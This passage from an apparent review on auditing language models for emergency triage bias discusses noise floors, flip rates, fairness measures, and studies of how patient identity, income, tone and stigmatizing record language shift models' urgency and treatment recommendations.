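For the shelter phrase, this is (40 − 15) / 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points, although 55 patients crossed the border.

In the pediatric audit, GPT-OSS-120B's upward and downward shifts nearly cancelled out. Each occurred at a rate of about 20%, so the net shift was only −0.009 levels, while the mean absolute shift was 0.675. These figures combine phrases that had different effects. Demographic phrases raised the urgency more often than they lowered it (31.5% against 21.3%), so other kinds of phrase presumably did the opposite. Auditors should therefore calculate the net shift for each phrase before averaging.

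### The noise floor

A model can give different answers to the same case even when the text is identical. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens. They ran 16 invented cases through six models, up to ten times each, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. For a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the two runs disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons overall, and in about 7.6% when the decision was whether the patient belonged in urgency level 1 or 2. The overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across the six models, and neither size nor developer predicted it. An auditor therefore has to measure how often the model being tested changes its answers when the input stays the same.

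Most of this noise is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token i has score yᵢ, its probability is

e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. At zero the model always picks that token, so in theory the same text should always get the same answer, as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) explains.

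The scores themselves can vary. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A commercial service processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that rounding alone doesn't fully explain the variation, because a calculation can repeat exactly for one batch and still come out differently in another. Services also save time by reusing earlier calculations when a request begins with text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this can change the output. This reuse could easily affect an audit, which sends the same instructions and cases repeatedly.

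These differences are tiny, so they matter mainly when two answers are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The model's answers are therefore likely to be noisiest for borderline patients, the ones an audit most needs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four models on their own computer. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated disagreement between repeated runs for three of them and reduced it from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. A model on a commercial service still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Special software can make the calculations repeat exactly, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slowed models by 34% on average.

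GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repeat runs of the pediatric cases, so random variation between runs can't explain why added phrases changed 41% of its answers. The changes might still come from adding any text at all, rather than from what the phrases said.

### Comparing the flip rate with the noise floor

It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and treat the remainder as the effect of the context. This can greatly understate the effect. Suppose a model assigns the woman with the ache level 2 in 50% of runs on the plain version, and in 40% when the note mentions the shelter. Otherwise it assigns level 3. Call these two probabilities p₀ and p₁. Two runs of the plain version differ with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀), which is 50%. Two runs of the shelter version differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), which is 48%. One run of each differs with probability

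p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = 30% + 20% = 50%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for any yes-or-no decision, this flip rate equals the average of the two noise floors plus (p₁ − p₀)². Here that is 49% + 1%, or 50%. Mentioning the shelter reduced the woman's chance of level 2 by ten percentage points but raised the flip rate only one point above the average noise floor. An auditor who had measured the noise floor on the plain version alone would have found no excess. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the phrase.

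The direction of the shifts is more informative. In the sum above, 30% is the chance of a downward shift and 20% is the chance of an upward one. The difference, p₀ − p₁, is the ten percentage points by which her chance of level 2 fell. Noise causes downward and upward shifts equally often on average, so it cancels out of the difference.

A simple test can then check whether an imbalance is larger than chance would produce. If the shelter phrase had no effect in the invented set, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would still occur 5.7% of the time, so the split is weak evidence of an effect. A split at least as uneven as the 40 to 15 among the crossings would occur only 0.1% of the time. The auditor should choose which measure to rely on before testing, because the most striking of several results is more likely to be due to chance.

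This test can miss a phrase that raises the urgency for some patients and lowers it for others. To find such effects, the auditor has to run both versions of each case repeatedly. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the versions in random order and using the deployed system's settings. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the noise for Claude Haiku 4.5, but an auditor should do this only if the hospital will too. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews reduced the noise by comparing versions run with the same seed, the number that determines a model's random draws.

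### The EQUITRIAGE audit of patient gender

*EQUITRIAGE*, an earlier study by the same two researchers, is one of the largest triage audits to use counterfactual pairs. It started from 9,368 short cases based on adult visits to a Boston emergency department between 2011 and 2019. The researchers balanced the cases across ESI levels and eight types of complaint. Each case included the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs, pain score and medicines, and an invented first name.

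For each of 9,346 cases, the researchers made a copy with the opposite gender and a new name typical of the same racial group. They left the other 22 cases unpaired because the complaint, such as a prostate problem, applied to only one sex. Five models judged both versions of each paired case at temperature zero.

The researchers set their cut-offs before running the models. They would attribute a flip rate below 5% to noise, treat 5% to 15% as concerning, and treat anything higher as systematic bias. A difference between the shares of women and men assigned level 1 or 2 was acceptable below 0.05, concerning from 0.05 to 0.10, and unacceptable above 0.20, which left the range from 0.10 to 0.20 unclassified. They also set a limit of 0.03 for the calibration gap, the largest difference between women's and men's hospital admission rates at the same assigned level, and two limits for differences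 in error rates, measured against the nurses' levels. Setting cut-offs in advance prevents researchers from adjusting them to fit the results, but it doesn't show that the cut-offs are appropriate.

The table gives results for the standard prompt, the first of four the researchers compared. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman received the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did.

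| Model | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio (95% interval) | Group difference | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.004 | 0.025 |

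DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 765 pairs and the man in about 356. The gap was widest for chest pain, at 91 pairs to 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Gemini's ratio also differed by age, at 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. The study calls these shifts undertriage, but the pairs alone can't establish that, and the models matched the nurse's level in only 35% to 44% of cases.

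A ratio can also make an imbalance look smaller than it is. Nemotron had so many flips that its ratio of 0.92 means men received the less urgent level in about 1.8 more pairs per 100 than women did. Gemini's ratio of 1.34 means women received it in about 1.7 more pairs per 100 than men did. Noise pulls the ratio toward 1 because it adds to both counts, but on average it doesn't change the difference between them.

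The researchers submitted 500 cases to Gemini twice to measure the noise floor. Of the 499 usable pairs, two differed, a rate of 0.4% with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 1.4%. The researchers concluded that all five models responded to gender more often than noise could explain. But they did not retest the other four models, and they retested Gemini through a different online service than in the main audit.

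Another part of the study gives a rough noise floor for all five models. One of the other prompts omitted the patient's name, age and sex, so the two versions of each pair should have been identical. The answers still differed in 0.5% of pairs for Gemini, 4.8% for GPT-4.1-Nano, 11.9% for DeepSeek, 13.5% for Mistral and 63.5% for Nemotron. These figures are only approximate for the main test because removing a patient's age can make a case harder to classify, but they suggest that gender did not cause most of the flips in DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. Nemotron's 43.8% is better evidence that its answers are unreliable for everyone than evidence that it treats women and men differently.

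DeepSeek's results show why the direction of flips matters as well as their rate. Its flip rate was almost the same whether the two versions differed in gender (12.0%) or were identical (11.9%). But the female-to-male ratio was 2.15 when gender differed and 1.00 when the versions were identical, so swapping the gender and name did affect its answers.

In a follow-up test of Gemini, the researchers changed only the gender, changed only the name, or removed both. Each edit changed 18% to 19% of the answers, although swapping name and gender together had changed only 11.7%. Many of the changed answers in the follow-up may be due to a switch between services, because the researchers ran it on the second service but apparently compared the results with original answers from the first.

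### Parity, invariance and calibration

All five models in *EQUITRIAGE* exceeded the 5% cut-off for flips but stayed within the limits for group difference and calibration. These results are compatible because the three measures assess different properties.

Group parity concerns how a model treats whole groups. It holds if women and men are equally likely to receive level 1 or 2:

P(D ≤ 2 | woman) = P(D ≤ 2 | man),

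where D is the assigned level. Invariance within pairs concerns the individual, and holds if the same patient gets the same level under either description. Calibration concerns the meaning of a level. If Y = 1 means that the patient needed hospital admission, a model is calibrated by sex when

P(Y = 1 | D = k, woman) = P(Y = 1 | D = k, man)

for every level k.

Parity can hold without invariance when upward and downward shifts in urgency cancel out. If the men who come to a hospital are sicker than the women, a model that doesn't respond to sex is invariant but won't produce parity, because it will assign level 2 to a larger share of the men. A set of counterfactual pairs can't reveal this difference because both groups contain the same cases.

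DeepSeek's results show how calibration can hold without invariance. Among patients it put in level 2, 58% of the women and 57% of the men had been admitted to the hospital. In level 3, the figure was 43% for both. Suppose a model puts 1,000 women in each level, with the same admission rates of 58% and 43%. If it then wrongly moves 40 borderline women from level 2 to level 3, and half of them needed admission, the rates become 58.3% and 43.3%. The calibration gap hardly changes, even though 40 women wait longer.

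Calibration and parity usually conflict when one group is sicker. If a larger share of men than women need admission, a calibrated model will generally have to assign a larger share of men to the urgent levels, which breaks parity. According to *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), no two of parity, calibration and equal error rates can hold together except in unrealistic conditions. Almost any model will therefore fail an audit that requires all three.

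Researchers have disagreed about whether demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are distinct. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies parity, and that any algorithm satisfying parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that parity describes only group statistics, and that for any model satisfying it, one can construct a causal account that fits the same data but in which the model treats individuals unfairly. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) sets out causal conditions under which the two standards coincide.

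An auditor who tests pairs directly doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the results show the 400 patients whose urgency level depended on their sex. Invariance, together with the direction of any shifts, is the right standard for deciding whether a phrase changed the answer. A hospital also needs parity and calibration figures from its real patients, since pairs can't show who arrives or what happens to them afterward. It should interpret those figures carefully, because recorded outcomes such as admission depend partly on doctors' decisions.

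## Responses to patients' identity and living conditions

Audits that change a patient's race, sex, sexuality, income or housing have produced conflicting results. Some models recommended more urgent care for disadvantaged patients and others recommended less urgent care, while some audits found no consistent difference. Much of the disagreement arises because the audits tested different models on different decisions.

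### Identity labels across nine models

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published the largest of these audits in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details but different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

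The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. Recommending no further testing could also lead to a less urgent level under the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). According to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, these differences did not match what doctors would recommend. The largest reported gap was in mental health assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended it six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for "other groups", but does not specify those groups.

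An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), describes a smaller test in more detail. It collected 432,000 answers to 500 invented cases, each written in 24 versions. The nine models were GPT-4o and eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families, all now about two years old.

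In that test, the labels changed triage priority very little. The models could answer only "urgent" or "non-urgent". Llama-3.1-70B's urgency score was 2.7% higher for Black and Native American patients than for patients without a label, and Gemma-2-9B's was 3.0% higher for unhoused patients. These were the only significant differences the researchers described for individual models, out of 207 comparisons (23 groups in nine models), so chance could explain them. But they compared the versions of each case as if they were unrelated cases, which makes small real effects harder to detect. When they pooled all nine models, they found slightly higher urgency for Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients.

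The effect on mental health recommendations was much larger. The models recommended an assessment about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients and 41% more often for unhoused patients. Two physicians reviewed the cases in which at least five models recommended an assessment only after the researchers added a label, and found no clinical reason for an assessment. One of these patients was a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box.

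The physicians' review is good evidence that these mental health recommendations were mistakes. The earlier version describes no similar review of triage priority, so the small upward shifts in priority could be either overtriage or corrections of answers that were not urgent enough.

### Race and sex

Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study, apparently the one by Zack and colleagues (2024), that found racial stereotyping in GPT-4. When the model described patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it made them Black 97% of the time. This shows that GPT-4 associated the disease with race, but not that it would assign a Black patient a different urgency level.

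Lee and colleagues tested urgency ratings directly by giving seven models each of 190 usable patient records with 12 combinations of race and sex. The table shows which groups each model rated most and least urgent on average.

| Model | Most urgent | Least urgent | Gap in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | American Indian and Native Hawaiian men | White men | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hispanic men | Black men | 0.08 |
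| GPT-4o-mini | Native Hawaiian women | White men | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | Hispanic men | American Indian men and women | 0.30 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Native Hawaiian women | American Indian men | 0.63 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black women | White and Asian men | 0.57 |
| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian women | Native Hawaiian men | 0.07 |

Lee and colleagues write that White men were the least preferred group in all seven models, but their figures show this in only three, including a tie in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found no significant differences by race or sex in Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. Comparing the highest and lowest of 12 averages also exaggerates the gaps, since some of the variation is due to chance.

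The four largest gaps may be based on far fewer than 190 patients. All 12 of GPT-4o-mini's averages match fractions with a denominator of 65, which suggests they cover 65 patients. The averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet similarly suggest 44, 60 and 42 patients. If the averages left out patients whose level never changed, GPT-4o-mini's gap across all 190 would be about 0.23 levels instead of 0.66. If the other patients' answers were missing, the sample was smaller than 190.

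Young and Matthews found no consistent effect of race or sex on pain management. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patient identities remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In 237 of 238 comparisons on clinician-written cases, the results ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on the ten-point pain scale.

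Their results for opioids are less conclusive. In the first part of the study, which used four models and six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between patient identities. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

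*A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to look for sex bias in nurses' decisions. The researchers took more than 150,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital and trained Mistral NeMo 12B, an open model, on half of them to reproduce the levels nurses had assigned. For the other half, they used another model to reverse the patient's sex in each record and compared the trained model's answers to the two versions.

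The answers differed in 8.4% of pairs. When a man's record was changed to a woman's, the triage level became less urgent in 4.9% of cases and more urgent in 3.6%. When a woman's record was changed to a man's, it became more urgent in 4.6% and less urgent in 3.8%. Women were therefore at a slight disadvantage in both comparisons. *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, found a disadvantage in the same direction with four other trained models.

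The first version of the Bordeaux paper reported that presenting a patient as female made a less severe score about 2.1% more likely, which would mean more than 200,000 such scores a year across France. The revised version lowers these figures to 1.1% and about 110,000. The original 2.1% appears to be the sum of the net shifts in the two directions (1.3 and 0.8 percentage points), while 1.1% is close to their average. Guerra-Adames and colleagues caution that even the lower national figure is not a count of harmed patients, because they haven't shown that the shifts affected anyone's care.

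The effect appeared mainly in records from female nurses and was close to zero for male nurses. A simpler model trained only on the Bordeaux records also showed a bias against women, though it was weaker on one of the two measures. This suggests the bias comes mostly from the hospital's data, not from Mistral NeMo's earlier training. The result is therefore evidence about past nursing decisions and a warning to anyone who trains a triage model on them, but it doesn't show how a general-purpose chatbot treats women.

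### Income, insurance and housing

Recent models can respond strongly to signs of poverty. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave models the same symptoms as in the test of patients' sex, headache and blurred vision, and added a sentence about insurance, work or housing. Each model answered every version 30 times. The table shows the sentences that led to the lowest and highest rates of emergency referral.

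| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (a "nicer" postcode) | 73% (uninsured, or in public housing) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs and no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) |

Gemini and Claude recommended emergency care more often for poorer patients. GPT-5.4-mini's results are harder to interpret, because its lowest and highest rates were both for patients without insurance. Those two rates differ by four answers out of 30, which could be due to chance.

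Wong also tested whether models infer income from a US ZIP code by comparing a high-income ZIP code with a low-income one in each of six cities or regions. Gemini sent 75.1% of patients from the poorer areas to the emergency room and 63.7% of those from the richer areas, and the rate was higher for the poorer area in all six pairs. Claude showed almost no difference. GPT-5.4-mini sent patients from the poorer areas slightly more often overall, but in only two of the six pairs.

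A plausible explanation is that the models treated poverty as a sign that a patient would have trouble getting a doctor's appointment. Gemini's severity rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 whichever sentence about income or housing Wong added, so the changes in where it sent patients apparently didn't come from a different assessment of their symptoms. Wong acknowledges that changing the recommendation can be sensible for someone who can't see a doctor soon. But a ZIP code is weak evidence of whether a particular person can get an appointment, and a model could ask the patient instead.

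The written explanations would not have revealed the effect, since none of 2,100 Gemini answers in the ZIP code test mentioned income, cost or location. In the earlier version of Omar's study, however, the researchers questioned GPT-4o about 40 mental health recommendations and concluded from its answers that the patient's identity had explicitly influenced 30 of them. Reading a model's reasons can therefore uncover some responses to identity, but if the reasons don't mention identity, that is only weak evidence that the model ignored it.

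### Why the findings conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies tested different tasks. In the earlier version of Omar's study, the same labels barely affected triage priority but strongly affected mental health recommendations, with the same models and cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but rated women's need for pain medicine lower. Models can therefore show no racial difference in pain management while race or sexuality strongly affects another decision. Some tasks also can't show an effect because the models give the same answer for every patient. Wong tried a case with abdominal symptoms, for example, and the models recommended the emergency room every time.

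Models also differ on the same task. Given identical text, Gemini responded to ZIP codes and Claude did not. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek assigned the less urgent level to women more often than to men, while Nemotron assigned it to men slightly more often. When Aljohani and colleagues added phrases about living conditions, MedGemma-27B-IT lowered the urgency far more often than it raised it (37.3% against 3.7%), but Qwen2.5-14B raised it slightly more often than it lowered it.

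Training may explain some of these differences. A model trained to copy Bordeaux's nurses will tend to reproduce their decisions about women. Lee and colleagues suggest that the safety training general-purpose models undergo may have led some of them to favor certain minority groups, but they couldn't test this because their audit compared only finished models.

Newer models don't always respond less to identity. Young and Matthews cite an earlier study in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently on a collection of pain cases. They later used cases from the same collection and found no consistent difference. But Wong found large effects of income and insurance in models available in June 2026. Those are the newest commercial models named in these audits, so the results don't show how later models behave.

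An audit's result can also depend on how the context is worded. Claude sent uninsured patients to the emergency room 37 percentage points more often than privately insured ones but did not respond to ZIP codes, so an auditor who tested only ZIP codes would have concluded that it ignored income. Wording mattered less for Young and Matthews, who found no consistent differences by race or sex whether they stated these or suggested them with names.

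Findings can appear to conflict in direction because they use different comparisons. In the pediatric audit, telling the base Qwen2.5-7B that a child was uninsured lowered the urgency in 14.5% of cases and raised it in 5.1%, compared with the plain case. Telling it that a child had commercial insurance lowered the urgency in 18.5% of cases and raised it in only 1.4%. The same answers therefore show a downward shift for uninsured children relative to the plain case, but an upward shift relative to commercially insured children.

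Whether a study finds bias also depends on its standard for a correct answer. Young and Matthews cite an audit that judged changes in priority by patients' outcomes. It found harmful changes when the text mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. A study that counts every change as bias could reach a different conclusion from the same answers. Studies also use different measures, which can't be averaged into one overall estimate of bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, lists accuracy scores, probability indices and shares of generated patients among them.

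Sample size explains some failures to find an effect. The net disadvantage for women in the Bordeaux study was about one patient in 100, and the researchers could detect it only because they had tens of thousands of pairs. In a sample of 190 patients with the same rates, about 16 would change level, perhaps nine to the woman's disadvantage and seven to the man's, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Small samples can also show an effect in the wrong direction by chance, but that doesn't explain the opposite results in large tests such as *EQUITRIAGE*. Differences between models and tasks better explain those.

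### When an upward shift does harm

Many of the shifts in these audits were toward more urgent care for disadvantaged patients. In an emergency department, whether such a shift is harmless or desirable depends on who else is waiting, because treating one patient sooner can make others wait longer.

Suppose five patients are waiting and a treatment room becomes free every 15 minutes, starting now. One patient is in level 2. The other four are in level 3, and the last of them to arrive is the 58-year-old woman with the ache, who lives in a shelter. Staff take level 2 patients first and otherwise follow the order of arrival. The table shows what happens if a model moves her to level 2 because of her housing.

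| Patient | Wait if she is in level 3 | Wait if she is in level 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 patient | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | None |
| First level 3 patient | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes longer |
| Second level 3 patient | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 15 minutes longer |
| Third level 3 patient | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 15 minutes longer |
| The woman with the ache | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes shorter |

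The total waiting time is 150 minutes in both cases. Whether the change reduces harm depends on who is most likely to be seriously ill. Assume that the expected harm from waiting equals a patient's risk of time-critical illness multiplied by the length of the wait. If her risk is p and the other three patients' risks are q₁, q₂ and q₃, moving her up reduces total harm when

45p > 15(q₁ + q₂ + q₃), which is the same as p > (q₁ + q₂ + q₃) / 3.

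Her risk must therefore be higher than the average risk of the three people she overtakes. If all four have a 3% risk, the benefit to her equals the harm to the others. If untreated illness raises her risk to 4.5%, moving her up does more good than harm. But if her risk is 3% and one of the three has a 9% risk, their average is 5%, and the move does more harm than good.

This calculation leaves out fairness. When the risks are equal, three people wait longer because they don't live in a shelter, even though the total harm is the same. Someone who holds the priority view might accept that. The calculation also assumes that each extra minute does the same damage, which isn't true of every illness.

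If the woman's symptoms alone justify level 2, the shift corrects a mistake, and the other patients should wait for her. Triage systems accept some overtriage as a safety margin, but that margin should depend on clinical uncertainty, not identity.

Other upward shifts can harm the patient directly. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries its own risks, and an unnecessary mental health assessment can stigmatize the patient or distract staff from a physical illness. One case in the earlier version of Omar's study was a 70-year-old with severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can be a sign of a torn aorta. At least five of the nine models added a mental health assessment when the patient was labeled, for example, Black, unhoused or gay. If staff began to suspect a psychological cause, the patient could wait longer for a scan of the aorta.

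Going to the emergency room can be expensive and time-consuming for a patient at home, and an uninsured patient may be least able to afford it. It may still be the right advice for symptoms like those in Wong's test. Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent assessment whatever the patient's income, so Gemini's mistake was to send too few of the richer patients. If that is right, a developer should close the gap by raising the referral rate for richer patients. Lowering it for poorer patients would make the answers just as consistent but leave more people without the care they need.

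## Responses to wording, labels in the record and other people's opinions

People can describe the same patient very differently. A frightened patient may write vividly about a mild pain, a tired doctor may note that the patient "claims" to be in pain, and the patient's husband may think it is nothing. Any of these descriptions can contain clinical evidence, so an auditor can't require a model to ignore them. In general, a model should respond to what someone observed, but not to the feeling or opinion that came with it.

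### Tone and style

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' treatment recommendations change when the gender markers, tone, typos and spacing in patients' messages are changed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by giving physicians the same kind of test.

The cases were posts from an online medical forum, invented summaries of cancer patients, primary care scenarios and dermatology cases. GPT-4o rewrote them to reverse the patient's gender or remove it. For the forum posts and cancer summaries, it also wrote one version in a more colorful tone and another in a more anxious, uncertain tone. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations, about three for each version they reviewed, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. Physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions: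 whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test, referral or similar resource. The correct answer was the one most physicians gave for the original version.

On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. The physicians' figure implies that one of the three disagreed with the other two on more than a quarter of the questions, so many of these cases had no obvious answer. The colorful tone lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B.

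Because some rewrites might have changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the four kinds of rewrite.

| | Overall | See a clinician | Test or referral | Manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
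| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −12.5 | −19.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −6.9 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −3.7 |

DeepSeek's overall loss may be overstated, because its three separate results average −10.9. The comparison also favors the physicians, because the researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians' majority answer did not change. This made a large drop in physicians' accuracy very unlikely. The models' losses are more informative, because most physicians saw no reason to change their advice in these cases.

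Rewording itself might explain the losses. Random variation between runs can't easily explain them, since it would affect both versions about equally. In the full set of cases, DeepSeek lost more than 12 points under every kind of rewrite, including those that changed only gender, so tone may have had little to do with it. The researchers did not include a neutral rewrite to check whether rewording alone causes losses. All five models are also now old.

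Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often increased this tendency, so the models were not simply dismissing emotional patients. Qwen2.5-32B was an exception on the question of managing at home, where some rewrites made its potentially harmful errors much more common.

Vivid language is sometimes clinical evidence. "The worst headache of my life, and it hit me in a second" describes sudden onset and extreme severity, while "I have a headache" describes neither. Severe distress can itself justify level 2 under the ESI. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two versions may differ clinically even if physicians gave the same yes-or-no answer to both. A physician might find one version more worrying and still recommend an appointment for each.

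An auditor can reduce this problem by stating the onset, duration and pain score identically in both versions. The two versions for the 58-year-old woman with the ache could then differ only in the sentence "I'm really scared". The model should not change her level because she expresses ordinary fear about chest pain, or lower it because she describes the pain calmly. But if she is too distressed to answer questions, or says that she wants to die, the model should respond to that directly.

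Models should respond differently to uncertain language. "I think it started this morning, but maybe it was last night" makes the history less reliable, so the model should ask about the timing and not assume the less worrying answer. Typos are usually due to the keyboard or how well someone writes English rather than illness, but sentences that stop making sense could be a sign of new confusion, which belongs in level 2. A model can't tell from one message how the person normally writes, so it should ask whether someone else is there and has noticed a change.

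### Labels and doubt in the medical record

Clinicians' opinions of a patient can stay in the record long after the visit. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* gives "non-compliant" and "poor historian" as examples, and warns that staff can copy such terms from one visit's notes into the next. A model may then treat one doctor's irritation as an established fact about the patient.

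In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respond to language that expresses doubt, blame or contempt toward patients. Clinical experts wrote one neutral case each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. The researchers then replaced up to 21 neutral phrases per case with phrases of this kind. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. Each text had 128 versions with different patient names, ages and other personal details.

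The models chose one of four treatment plans, which scored 0, 50, 50 or 100 points depending on how much care they offered. For the patient with sickle cell disease, a non-opioid painkiller scored lowest and a large dose of a strong opioid scored highest. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single phrase produced a significant change, and more phrases produced larger ones. Expressions of doubt reduced treatment most. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, gender, age or name.

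The effect was largest for fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because no laboratory test confirms the illness, so a model has little to rely on except the patient's account. The same could be true of many patients at triage, who don't have test results yet.

These scores measure the intensity of treatment, not urgency, and more treatment isn't always better. The knee pain case got the full score only if the model both ordered an MRI scan and referred the patient to a surgeon. Some of the replacements changed the facts as well as the tone. For example, "Range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" became "poor effort with range of motion testing", which removes a sign of pain. The study had only one underlying case per condition, so the 128 versions show that the effect doesn't depend on one patient's identity, but it may not be as large in other cases.

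Doubt in a record is useful when it comes with an observation. If a nurse wrote that a patient who reported being unable to move his arm later lifted a bag with it, a doctor or a model could weigh that against other findings. "Claims" and "insists" show only that the writer was skeptical. An auditor can test whether a model responds to such wording by replacing "reports" with "claims" and leaving every finding unchanged. The urgency level the model assigns should stay the same.

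UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested the effect of labels on decisions about who should be seen first. They used records from two US academic hospitals to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, then asked three open models to predict which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. With neutral records, all three did much better than chance. The researchers then added information such as age, mental health history, substance use or frequent visits, and looked at how the models' choices changed.

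Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports results from the 221,556 comparisons, which covered 18 kinds of added detail. Each comparison involved two patients, only one of whom had later deteriorated. Labeling that patient a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice in up to 9.5%. Details about race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful change.

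These results are stronger evidence of error than a change of answer alone, which may be from a wrong answer to a right one. The researchers knew which patient had got worse, so they could tell when a label had changed a correct choice to a wrong one. Suppose a model picks the sicker patient in 700 of 1,000 neutral pairs. If the label reverses 94 of those choices and corrects none, the total falls to 606. If the label also corrects some wrong choices, the net loss is smaller.

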